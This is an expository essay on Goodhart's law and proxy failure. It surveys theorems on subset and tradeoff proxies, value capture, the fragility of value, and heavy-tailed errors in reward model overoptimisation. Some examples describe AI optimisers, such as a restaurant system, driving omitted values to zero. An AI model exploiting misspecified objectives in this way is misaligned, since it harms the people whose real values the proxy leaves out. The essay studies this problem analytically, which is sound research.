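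In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, true value is their sum, *x* + *y*, and limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice the resources of the one before, so the best state has equal amounts of both, (3.32, 3.32), with each using 10 of the 20 units of resources. Maximising happiness alone takes the world to (4.25, 0), where beauty uses only 1 unit of resources and happiness uses the other 19.

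Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a true value of 6. The optimiser first uses spare resources to raise happiness to about 3.58 while beauty stays at 3, which brings true value to about 6.58, close to the maximum. It then starts giving up beauty for happiness, and by the time happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, true value is back to 6. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness requires giving up all the remaining beauty, and true value drops to 4.25. Most of the loss therefore comes at the end, when the gains on the proxy are smallest.

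Neth points out that the theorem's proof assumes nothing about true value, so the theorem also covers a proxy that people don't value at all but use because it is correlated with something they do value. Suppose a department cares only about discoveries but counts citations. If discoveries and citations both take up research time, maximising citations drives discoveries to their minimum, however closely the two were correlated before. This is one explanation of why a correlation can disappear under optimisation pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that even when a measure and its target are positively correlated under ordinary conditions, the policy with the highest expected score on the measure may not be the best for the target.

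### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the state described by their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem adds a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

The condition is called compactness. For any level of true value, the states that reach that level and stay within the resource limit, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds, must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any one direction leaves the set, because either true value falls below the level or the resources run out. By the theorem, compactness holds exactly when, for every subset proxy and every level of true value, however low, fully optimising the proxy takes true value to that level or below, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

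We can see this in Neth's example by letting beauty fall below zero, into ugliness. Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, because there are only 20 units of resources and 2^4.32 is about 20. If beauty can fall to −10, the optimiser takes it there, which adds about 0.07 units of happiness compared with stopping at zero and brings true value to about −5.68. If beauty can fall to −100, the gain in happiness is still about 0.07, and true value is about −95.68.

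The general proof is similar. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states that reach the chosen level of true value. From that state, the optimiser can lower an attribute that the proxy omits a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, which increases the score. The highest possible score must therefore belong to a state below the chosen level of true value.

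Compactness is plausible when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true value it adds per unit of resources spent on it. They prove, under some further technical assumptions, that compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Advertising revenue could be like this, since the first million might keep the platform running and the hundredth million might add very little.

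Neth gives an example where compactness fails. Resources require *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Giving up one unit of *x* always allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. Omitting *x* is therefore harmless, because maximising either the proxy or the full function puts all resources into *y*.

### Neth's objections and the balance conditions

The happiness and beauty example illustrates both of Neth's objections to compactness. The example satisfies compactness, but someone who starts from (2, 2) ends up slightly better off because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness is therefore too weak to explain why proxies fail.

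Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every true value function with a lower bound. If no state can be worth less than 0, then every state that meets the resource constraint is worth at least 0, and these states don't form a compact set, since attributes can fall forever when we ignore their own lower bounds. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state exactly as the old function did. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and maximising happiness still takes the world to (4.25, 0), but compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems for decisions under uncertainty, so there are independent reasons to avoid them.

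Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could fairly reply that unlimited loss requires a scale with no lower bound, so the restriction is natural for their theorem. But most people who worry about proxies would worry just as much about a large, limited loss, and Neth proposes two conditions that cover that case.

**Minimal Balance** is the condition that in every feasible state that maximises true value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy drives all the unmentioned attributes to their minimum, so if the condition holds, the result cannot be one of the best states. Neth supports the condition by imagining the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of them, and it would be surprising if the best overall deal gave nothing to any of the people the proxy leaves out.

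However, a proxy that leaves out a value can still lead to the best feasible state. Suppose happiness (*x*) requires many more resources, so that the constraint is 2^(*x*+3) + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and true value is *x* + 2*y*, where *y* is beauty. Even the first small increase in happiness now means giving up beauty that is worth more. The best feasible state therefore has no happiness, and maximizing a proxy that includes only beauty leads to it. Neth uses this case to show that compactness can hold when Minimal Balance fails.

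Minimal Balance guarantees only that the proxy's outcome falls short of the best one, which is a weak criticism of the proxy. **Actual Balance**, a stronger condition, requires that some unmentioned attribute be above its minimum today, and that every feasible state where this attribute is at its minimum be worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, it implies that fully optimising the proxy makes things worse than doing nothing. Things may improve at first or get worse from the start.

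Actual Balance holds when the present state is better than the best state without the unmentioned attribute. In Neth's example, the best world without beauty is worth 4.25. The condition therefore holds if the present state is (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails if it is (2, 2), which is worth 4. It also holds at (4, 0.5), which is worth 4.5, even though that world is hardly balanced. The condition is therefore easiest to believe where things are already going fairly well. Neth compares it to Chesterton's fence, the idea that we shouldn't remove something until we know why it is there. Someone living in desperate circumstances might reasonably answer that she would accept a world without beauty if it had enough food.

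A critic could also say that Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem establishes that the attribute will fall to its minimum, and the condition is that this would be worse than the status quo, so there isn't much left to prove. But the condition does make it clear that people should argue about whether gains on the proxy could ever make up for losing the attribute completely.

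Neth's conditions also require less of true value than compactness does. Compactness still holds after a change of scale and zero point, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it may not hold after other changes that keep the ranking the same. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, which can leave some states incomparable, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Someone who thinks that some values are incomparable can therefore deny that true value is a single function and still accept Actual Balance, as long as she agrees that the present is better than any world where the neglected attribute has fallen as far as it can.

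### Limits of the model

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in 2020 and published the reviewers' comments. One reviewer wrote that the assumptions about everything strictly increasing with each attribute were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might think more was happening than really was. The reviewer restated the first theorem as the claim that if moving in one direction always makes room for gains in other directions, an optimal agent will move as far in that direction as it can. This reviewer raised the paper's score to 7 after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed simplifying the model. Another reviewer found it obvious that omitting attributes could make the user much worse off. A third was pleased to see a formal version of an argument that Stuart Russell and others had made informally.

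The assumption about cost is the most restrictive because it implies that attributes always compete for resources, when in reality some help produce others. A department that exhausts its researchers will soon publish fewer papers, so letting them sleep helps a system maximise publication count, even though the proxy doesn't include sleep.

The result can be very different when the value being maximised depends on the one left out. Suppose people can't be happy in very ugly surroundings, so that happiness can be at most twice beauty. Maximising happiness in Neth's example then leads to (4, 2), because any further cut in beauty would reduce happiness too. True value is 6, which is no worse than at (3, 3) and much better than at (2, 2). The unmentioned attributes most at risk are therefore those that the optimiser can reduce without lowering its own score.

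The model also covers only the long run. The theorems don't determine how quickly the unmentioned attributes fall, and the first steps may be beneficial. A department that revises its formula every three years might never reach the harmful stage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy over time. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to hope that we die before the proxy fails.

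The basic model has no uncertainty. Neth suggests replacing the amount of each attribute with its expected amount, and the results still hold. But this version can't represent people who care about how attributes occur together, like the person in the last section who thought beauty was worth little without happiness. Both of her coin flips had the same expected amounts of happiness and beauty, so the revised model would have to treat the two flips as equally good.

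The model also leaves out other agents and events outside the optimiser's control. A government that maximises economic growth can't drive everything else to its minimum, because it has limited power over people's friendships or the weather. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure but thinks it unwise to count on this. Outside events could just as easily push the world into conditions where a proxy that used to work fails. The model also deals mainly with proxies that omit attributes, but a tradeoff proxy, which includes them all, can fail too.

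### Broad and narrow functions

Neth poses a dilemma between broad utility functions, which nobody can write down, and narrow ones, which leave some values out. The balance conditions strengthen this dilemma, because under a condition like Actual Balance, maximising a narrow function is eventually harmful.

He compares this with a debate about induction, the practice of drawing general conclusions from particular cases. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel developed formal systems of inductive reasoning. Nelson Goodman objected that these systems gave sensible results only if someone had already chosen sensible basic predicates, and that they provided no way to choose them. Decision theory has a similar gap, because people can use its mathematics to maximise a function, but not to choose the right one.

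Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures, which tell people to maximise some measure of good outcomes, are often self-defeating in the long run. His examples are cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He makes the same criticism of policies that aim only at raising GDP. He thinks the problem is worse for AI systems, because developers often train them under heavy optimisation pressure and a widely used system can do more damage. His objection is to using a formula to make decisions, so a consequentialist could accept it and still believe that the best action is the one with the best outcome.

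The dilemma is less sharp than it sounds, because a function can include more or fewer values. In the recommendation example, true value starts at 16 and could reach 20. If the proxy is the sum of one, two or three of the four attributes, true value ends at 10, about 14.1 or about 17.3. The omitted attributes fall to zero each time, but true value still rises above its starting point when the proxy includes three attributes, while it falls with one or two.

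How much this helps depends on which values are still left out. In that example, the attributes matter equally and none can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin their paper with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. He would have starved even if his wish had covered everything he cared about except food.

How much the function controls also matters. A council that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose a plan for an empty plot may compare three plans, not every possible state of the town, and other people can still object to the result. Neth's argument is much stronger against a system that keeps raising one number as far as it can. He agrees that proxies can improve things in the short run.

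### Value capture

The discussion so far has treated people's values as fixed while an optimiser changes the world. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers leading to a single value could represent human preferences in general. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a common way values change. People start with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version, such as a score or a ranking. People adopt this version without adapting it, and it comes to dominate their decisions.

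One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided steps were more important than art or friendship; the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

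Nguyen's main case study comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who examined the *US News and World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, and choosing between them made students think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking formula gives most weight to new students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment rate, and gives no credit for serving a poor local community. Schools that kept doing so dropped in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most schools eventually abandoned their original missions. Nguyen says the schools may just have been responding to bad incentives, but many students came to care about the rankings directly, which is value capture.

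A person can use a proxy without undergoing value capture. Someone might count her steps for a few months, ask herself whether she feels healthier, and stop if she doesn't. She is still judging the step count by her fuller idea of health. Value capture can also be hard to notice. An academic may go on saying that he values truth and understanding while judging every article by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the measure changes how the academic applies his values but not how he describes them. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen himself came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the rankings, grew bored with his own writing and nearly left the profession before he gave up the metrics.

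Neth thinks proxy failure explains why value capture is often bad. If people maximise a simplified measure, they will eventually lose what it leaves out. Value capture also makes the loss harder to correct. A department that still cares about significance can see that its papers are getting worse and change the formula, but one that has come to care only about the publication count will think everything is going well.

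Nguyen has a different explanation, which doesn't require a fixed true value. People need to adjust their values to their own lives, and they do this by trying out a goal and noticing how it feels to live with it. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb harder and harder routes and was miserable. He was much happier once he looked for elegant routes and tried to climb them gracefully. If he had treated the difficulty scale as final, he might never have found this out. On this view, value capture can harm someone who has no settled values yet, because it stops her from developing them.

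Nguyen thinks institutions need narrow metrics, which limits how much designing better ones can help. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, where a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, so it was a good measure of what land was worth to the people living on it. But only locals could tell how big a hide was in a given place. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, because an acre ignores the quality of the land and so is the same size everywhere. If Nguyen is right, large institutions will keep producing subset proxies even when the people who design them know exactly what they are leaving out.

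Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. Fitbits seem to get people to walk more, and many people buy them for that reason. A shared measure also makes it easier for people to explain their choices to others. His complaint is that the drawbacks, unlike these benefits, are hard to see.

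## Aggregates that weigh the values wrongly

Suppose the people who maximised happiness alone in Neth's example add beauty to the formula, but with too small a weight. They now maximise *x* + 0.05*y*, where *x* is happiness, *y* is beauty, and resources still require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The result is again (4.25, 0), with no beauty. From there, adding a little beauty would reduce happiness by about 0.053 units per unit of beauty, while beauty adds only 0.05 per unit to the formula's total. The formula includes both values, but true value is 4.25 when it could have been 6.64.

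The new formula is a tradeoff proxy. A function doesn't have to be contrived to do this kind of damage. As the weight on beauty rises from about 1/19 to 19, the best point under the formula moves along the whole Pareto frontier, from all happiness to all beauty.

### The worst point on the frontier

Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, true value is a continuous function that rises with each attribute on a list, and a tradeoff proxy is any other continuous function that rises with each of the same attributes. The feasible set is bounded. They show that, for any level of true value below the best attainable, fully optimising some tradeoff proxy brings true value to that level or lower exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value that low.

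Full optimisation always ends on the frontier, because at any other point it is possible to raise one attribute without lowering another, which raises the proxy score. True value therefore can't fall below that of the worst frontier point. Any frontier point can also be the optimum of some proxy. Every other feasible combination has less of at least one attribute than that point does, so we can construct a function that penalises any shortfall from the point very heavily and gives only a tiny credit for any surplus. This function still rises with every attribute, but its highest feasible score is at the chosen point.

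Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that runs a restaurant, buying the ingredients and preparing the meals. Its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. Better ingredients mean fewer but more satisfying meals. The owners presumably want a compromise, but some function that increases with both attributes is highest at the end of the frontier where the number of meals is as large as possible and satisfaction is zero.

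The theorem also limits how much harm wrong weights can do. In Neth's example, the worst points on the frontier are its two ends, each worth 4.25. A world that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, worth 4, therefore can't end up worse off under any fully optimised tradeoff proxy, however bad its weights, although a world that starts with 3 units of each, worth 6, can. If beauty can fall below zero, the frontier extends further and larger losses are possible, but only if the weights are very wrong. Reducing beauty to −10, for example, requires giving it a weight of about 1/20,000.

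Optimizing a tradeoff proxy usually doesn't lead to the worst feasible outcome. A restaurant that serves nobody and satisfies nobody, for example, is worse than any point on its frontier, so no tradeoff proxy leads there. Cross and colleagues show that reaching the worst outcome requires a feasible point that has neither more of everything nor less of everything than any other point, as at the left and right corners of a tilted rhombus. They call this possible but "not terribly natural". Feasible sets where no tradeoff proxy does any harm are equally unnatural. One example is a world where a single state has the most of every attribute, so nobody has to trade one for another.

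### Errors in a few places and errors everywhere

Cross and colleagues have two other results, which concern functions that pass a test of agreement with true value. The first lies behind the railway example, where one error was enough because people rated no state as perfect. If they do rate some states as perfect, with a score of 1, a harmful function has to get more wrong. It must mark down every perfect state as well as overrating the worst one, because otherwise an optimiser might settle on a perfect state. With 100 states of which 9 are perfect, a function has to be wrong about at least 10 of them before optimising it is certain to lead to the worst. (This assumes that people's ratings take at least three different values.)

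The second result concerns a continuous world, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test samples states at random and requires that the proxy and true value rarely differ by more than some tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the permitted failures, some proxy passes the test even though optimising it drives true value to its minimum. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at the worst state. The test almost never samples the spike, but a strong optimiser will find it.

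As in the railway example, the proof shows only that such a function exists, and Cross and colleagues admit that this one is not natural. There is some evidence that machine learning tends to produce simple functions, and a function with a single very narrow spike may not count as simple. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make the same function look much more or less probable.

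The spike matters because the test allows a large error somewhere. If the proxy were never off by more than 1 point at any feasible state, the state that maximises it would be at most 2 points worse than the best one, since the proxy's score could be at most 1 point too low for the best state and at most 1 point too high for the chosen one. A function that is slightly wrong everywhere is therefore safe under any amount of optimisation pressure, while one that is exactly right almost everywhere may not be. People mostly check a formula against cases they have already met, so they learn little about its largest error.

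### Wrong weights and wrong shape

An aggregate can give values the wrong weights, or it can misrepresent how the importance of a value changes as people get more of it. The second mistake is often worse. Suppose a town council divides 100 units of money between parks (*x*) and libraries (*y*), and true value is √*x* + √*y*. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first park does more good than the twentieth. The best division is 50 each, which gives a true value of 14.14.

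The table gives the results of maximising this function and three wrong ones. The last column applies if the true value is instead √(*xy*), which suits goods that are useless without each other, such as a clinic's doctors and its medicines.

| Function maximised | Division (*x*, *y*) | Worth if true value is √*x* + √*y* | Worth if true value is √(*xy*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* + √*y* | 50, 50 | 14.14 | 50 |
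| 2√*x* + √*y* | 80, 20 | 13.42 | 40 |
| 10√*x* + √*y* | 99, 1 | 10.95 | 9.9 |
| 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* | 100, 0 | 10 | 0 |

The second function loses only 5% of the attainable value, even though it gives parks twice the correct weight. The last function has almost perfect weights but loses 29%, more than the third function, which has a weight that is wrong by a factor of ten. In the last function, a unit spent on parks always adds 0.51 and a unit spent on libraries always adds 0.49, no matter how many parks there are already, so the whole budget goes to parks. The town would have been just as well off spending 25 units on each, which is half the budget. If it were dividing the budget between doctors and medicine for a clinic, it would spend all 100 units on doctors and have no medicine.

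This mistake is easy to make because a curve looks like a straight line over a small range. If the council starts with 50 units each for libraries and parks and considers moving one unit from libraries to parks, true value changes by less than 0.001, and the straight-line formula's score also barely changes. Experience with such small adjustments would not make the error obvious. It shows up only when the council follows the formula a long way, which makes it a case of extremal Goodhart.

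A formula in which returns diminish too slowly also magnifies errors in the weights. Suppose the council gives parks a weight of 0.6 and libraries 0.4, when the weights should be equal. If the formula correctly uses square roots, the council spends 69 units on parks and 31 on libraries and loses about 2% of the achievable value. If the formula instead raises each amount to the power 0.9, the council spends 98 on parks and 2 on libraries and loses about 21%.

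A household budget gives another way to measure the loss from wrong weights. Suppose a household's true value is the sum of *c* ln *x* over all the goods it buys, where *x* is the amount of a good, *c* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The household does best by spending a share of its budget on each good equal to that good's weight. A shopper with the wrong weights, *ĉ*, spends those shares instead and loses the sum of *c* ln(*c*/*ĉ*) in true value. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to measure how far one set of proportions is from another.

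Because the formula is logarithmic, any loss of utility can be expressed as an equally bad budget cut. If two goods matter equally but the shopper thinks one matters twice as much as the other, the household's loss is equivalent to a budget cut of about 6%. With ten equally important goods, underrating one by a factor of ten is equivalent to a cut of about 13%. Overrating one by the same factor is equivalent to a cut of about 34%, because it takes money away from nine goods instead of one. As the weight on any good shrinks towards zero, the loss of utility grows without limit. In this model, leaving a value out is the extreme case of giving it too little weight.

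### When an extreme outcome is right

Some functions should lead to extremes. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot on a row of three squares. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the possibility that only the turns it spends on the left square matter, and 49.9% to the possibility that only the turns it spends on the right square matter. It can't find out which is true. The policy with the highest expected value is to go left and stay there forever, even though this ignores a possibility that is almost as likely.

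Armstrong argues that this isn't a Goodhart failure, though to many people it looks like a typical one. Suppose someone wants the robot on the right, but has to choose a policy before she learns which possibility the robot finds more likely. If the robot is equally likely to favour either side, she should want it to pick one and stay there, because going back and forth would waste turns in the middle. She will be disappointed if she then learns that it favours the left, but she will have lost a fair bet.

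The council's straight-line formula has the same structure. Suppose the council has 100 units of money to spend and sees a 51% chance that residents care only about parks and a 49% chance that they care only about libraries. If each unit does as much good as the last, spending everything on parks is narrowly the best choice, with an expected value of 51 against 50 for an even split. If value instead rises with the square root of spending, the same probabilities make the best division about 52 to 48. That division has an expected value of 7.07, compared with 5.1 for spending everything on parks.

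Armstrong thinks this is why extreme outcomes frighten us. We know that our values have diminishing returns, but we discuss them with linear examples. In his example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. He also shows that even very weak diminishing returns change the robot's behaviour. If the value of each extra turn on a square falls roughly with the logarithm of the turns already spent there, and the robot discounts the future at all, the best policy keeps going back to both squares for any nonzero probabilities.

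The effect of a small error in the weights also depends on the available options. Armstrong adds a square that is worth 0.7 if the left is what matters and 0.5 if the right is. The robot should now stay there, because the new square's expected value is about 0.6, against 0.501 for the left square. He describes the difference using the shape of the Pareto frontier between the two possible goals. Small errors about the goals' importance have small effects if the frontier is rounded, but can move the outcome from one end to the other if it is flat. Diminishing returns make the frontier rounded. When we plot the council's options by the value they produce, *u* = √*x* from parks and *v* = √*y* from libraries, the budget limit becomes *u*² + *v*² = 100, which is a quarter of a circle.

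If the frontier is flat and value really is linear, a small error in the weights can change the outcome completely but loses little value. Suppose the correct formula is 0.49*x* + 0.51*y* and the council uses 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*. It builds only parks when it should have built only libraries, and the town gets a value of 49 instead of 51. The large losses come from using a linear formula when true value is not linear.

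Armstrong concludes that people shouldn't fear Goodhart effects too much if four conditions hold. The optimiser has to weigh all the candidate utility functions by their probability instead of maximising the likeliest one. The right function has to be among the candidates, and it can't have a low probability just because it is complicated. The functions need a common scale, or the optimiser will put most of its effort into whichever is easiest to push to a high number. And if the right function has diminishing returns, the learning process has to include them.

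These conditions are hard to meet. Armstrong thinks the second is the hardest to ensure, because the functions people can write down tend to be simpler than their values. The common scale brings back the problem of comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's, and he grants that every standard method of normalisation introduces its own distortions. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* adds that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that getting the rate wrong causes a slightly milder version of the same problem. The power-0.9 formula above is an example of this error.

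Another commenter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, objects that the argument assumes the robot can never learn which possibility is true. If it can learn, committing to its current best guess is almost always a mistake. Armstrong agrees. His argument supports extremes only for someone who has already gathered all the information she can and whose values are linear.

### Is value fragile?

The fragility of value is the thesis that losing even a small part of what we care about could lead to a future most of us would find unacceptable. Cross and colleagues credit the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with introducing this use of "fragility" in 2009. The reference page *Complexity of value* compares the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

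In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Carlsmith goes through Yudkowsky's examples of what a powerful optimiser might do if it had all our values but one. Without our dislike of boredom, it might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. If it didn't value contact with reality, it might put everyone in machines that simulate a good life. If it didn't value consciousness, it might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody feels. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

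The examples all omit a value, and an optimiser that gives no weight to novelty will sacrifice it, as with any subset proxy. How much is lost depends on the shape of true value. If novelty contributes to value as libraries do in √*x* + √*y*, a world without it is worse but still has value. If it contributes as medicines do in √(*xy*), a world without it has no value. The fragility thesis is most plausible as the claim that several of our values work like the medicines, and the phone number is a good analogy only if they do.

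In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a future scores 90% on each, it has about 35% of the possible value. If it scores 100% on nine and zero on the tenth, it has no value. Very good futures can therefore be rare even among those that score well on average across the factors.

They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with no war and very little suffering. Then they list ways it could still have gone badly wrong. It might contain digital minds that people own and use as tools. It might allow some suffering for the sake of autonomy when suffering ought to count for much more. It might consist of nearly identical lives when diversity matters, or tolerate extreme inequality. In several of these cases, the inhabitants could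 care about happiness, freedom and avoiding suffering, and still weigh them wrongly against each other.

An obvious objection is that the common-sense utopia sounds wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value by gambles, so that one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than having the second for certain. If the common-sense utopia achieves less than half of the possible value, we should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to having the utopia for certain. They concede that this isn't intuitively obvious. It seems to me a serious problem for their view, and people who would refuse the gamble have a reason to think that value isn't a product of so many factors, or that it levels off once things are good enough.

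Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible moral view that is easy to satisfy. Views on which value is linear, and so has no upper limit, are also hard to satisfy. According to a summary of their argument, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a mostly-great future on such views must use almost all available resources. If people divide resources equally among ten uses and only one is valuable, they achieve 10% of the possible value. Linear views therefore rate mixtures poorly but can accept extremes, and the reverse is true of views with diminishing returns.

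A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. How much people would lose by missing the right future is a separate question from whether they will agree on what it is and aim for it.

A claim that value is fragile also needs to specify which changes it is fragile under. Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's observation that deleting boredom or consciousness is a very specific way of being slightly different. *Formalizing the fragility of values* makes a similar point mathematically. Putting a minus sign in front of a value function barely changes its description but leads to the worst possible outcome. Small changes usually have small effects, though, for instance when the function is smooth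 and bowl-shaped and the change slightly moves its lowest point. Similarly, in the council's budget, moderate changes in the weights did little harm, while a change in the shape did a lot. Judging whether an aggregate is safe therefore requires asking what kind of mistake its designers are likely to have made.

### Other people's values

Carlsmith raises a problem for anyone who accepts a strong form of the fragility thesis. If optimising slightly wrong values is disastrous, and people's values differ slightly, then one person's ideal future may be a disaster by another's standards. A common example of AI risk is a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith asks whether most humans would be paperclip maximisers relative to each other.

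Some of these differences are large. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss inside a machine, which Yudkowsky treats as the loss of nearly everything. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday questions, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one. Carlsmith wonders whether classical utilitarians would themselves split into factions, each with its own conception of perfect pleasure.

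The harm done by wrong weights again depends on the shape of the value functions. Suppose Ann values spending *x* on parks and *y* on libraries at 2√*x* + √*y*, and Ben values it at √*x* + 2√*y*. If Ann controls the whole budget, she spends 80 units on parks and 20 on libraries, and Ben gets 80% of the value he would have got by choosing for himself. An even split gives each of them 95%. If their values are linear instead, 2*x* + *y* and *x* + 2*y*, Ann spends everything on parks and Ben gets 50%. An even split then gives each of them 75%, the same as they would get on average by tossing a coin for control. Both cases are far milder than the paperclip case because Ann and Ben want more of the same things. The harm is serious when one person gives no weight to something that another considers essential, as the friends who are happy with the experience machine do.

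One reply to Carlsmith is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough, so Yudkowsky and these friends might eventually agree about boredom and reality. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Reflection might just as easily make people's values diverge, since everyday moral views agree mainly about familiar cases. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a long stretch of track before branching off to opposite ends of the map.

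Another possible answer is that some wants saturate. Much of what people want is for themselves and their families, and there may be a limit to how much of a galaxy anyone can use. Once those wants are satisfied, more impartial values could guide how the rest is used. Saturation is an extreme form of diminishing returns, and it would make sharing easy. But Carlsmith points out that it too is an assumption about human psychology, and that if it solves the problem for humans, people could try to build AI systems whose values also saturate.

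Carlsmith questions the scenario, which is about how much we would like the universe if one person became superintelligent, turned all her wishes into a consistent utility function and rearranged everything to maximise it. Almost nobody could do this to everyone's satisfaction. In practice, people with different values can live together because laws, incentives and the power of others prevent anyone from taking over. He also thinks that very many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser even with complete control. So both concentrated power and mistaken values contribute to the danger.

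A balance of power is not enough by itself, though. Carlsmith imagines a world divided among machines that maximise staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies, with no humans left. It has no dictator, but it isn't much better than a world of paperclips. He concludes that good values need a real share of the power, at least enough to protect them, but not all of it.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that if sharing the world with powerful beings whose values differ from ours were bad for us, population growth would be bad for us too, since every new person has slightly different values and reduces our relative power. The reader doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader accepts that AI systems could be dangerous if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

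This is a good objection to the idea that any difference in values is a threat, but it doesn't refute the fragility thesis. New people arrive with roughly the same abilities as everyone else, they trade with their neighbours, and none of them can optimise the world alone. Population growth is therefore evidence about how different values coexist when power is spread out, while the fragility thesis is about what happens when everything is optimised for one set of values.

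## When harder optimisation does harm and when it does not

Full optimisation can turn a single mistake in a proxy into a large loss. Most real selection stops well short of full optimisation, and people who use a proxy rarely know what its mistake is. We can model this by treating each option's score as its true value plus a random error, and asking how the true value of the chosen options changes as selection gets stricter.

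### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a research council rates 10,000 departments and funds those with the highest ratings. Each rating is the department's true quality, *V*, plus an error, *X*. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier case of regressional Goodhart, a department rated 4 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality is the rating multiplied by Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the error had three times the variance of quality, a rating of 4 would imply an expected quality of only 1. In both cases, a higher rating means a better department on average, so stricter selection does no harm.

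Now suppose the ratings are exactly right, except that a clerk mistakenly adds 20 points to the ratings of ten random departments. These ratings are more accurate overall, because their error has a variance of 0.4 instead of 1. The table gives the average quality of the departments the council funds.

| Share of departments funded | Quality with normal errors | Quality with clerk's slips |
|---|---|---|
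| 10% | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0 |

If the council funds only ten departments, it funds the ten slips, and it would have done as well by drawing lots.

The slips are a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, one where the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme. Take two quantities that add up to 10. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, they are about nine million times as likely to be 5 and 5 as 9 and 1. If the likelihood of each value *x* is instead proportional to 1/*x*³, they are about 21 times as likely to be 9 and 1 as 5 and 5. So when true value is normal, a very high score is evidence of high true value if the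 errors are also normal, but mostly evidence of a large error if they are heavy-tailed.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between the goal and the measure among the options that score highest on the measure. This correlation falls to zero in the weak form of Goodhart's law and becomes negative in the strong form, where further optimisation does harm. Most of the results assume that the measure's error is independent of the goal.

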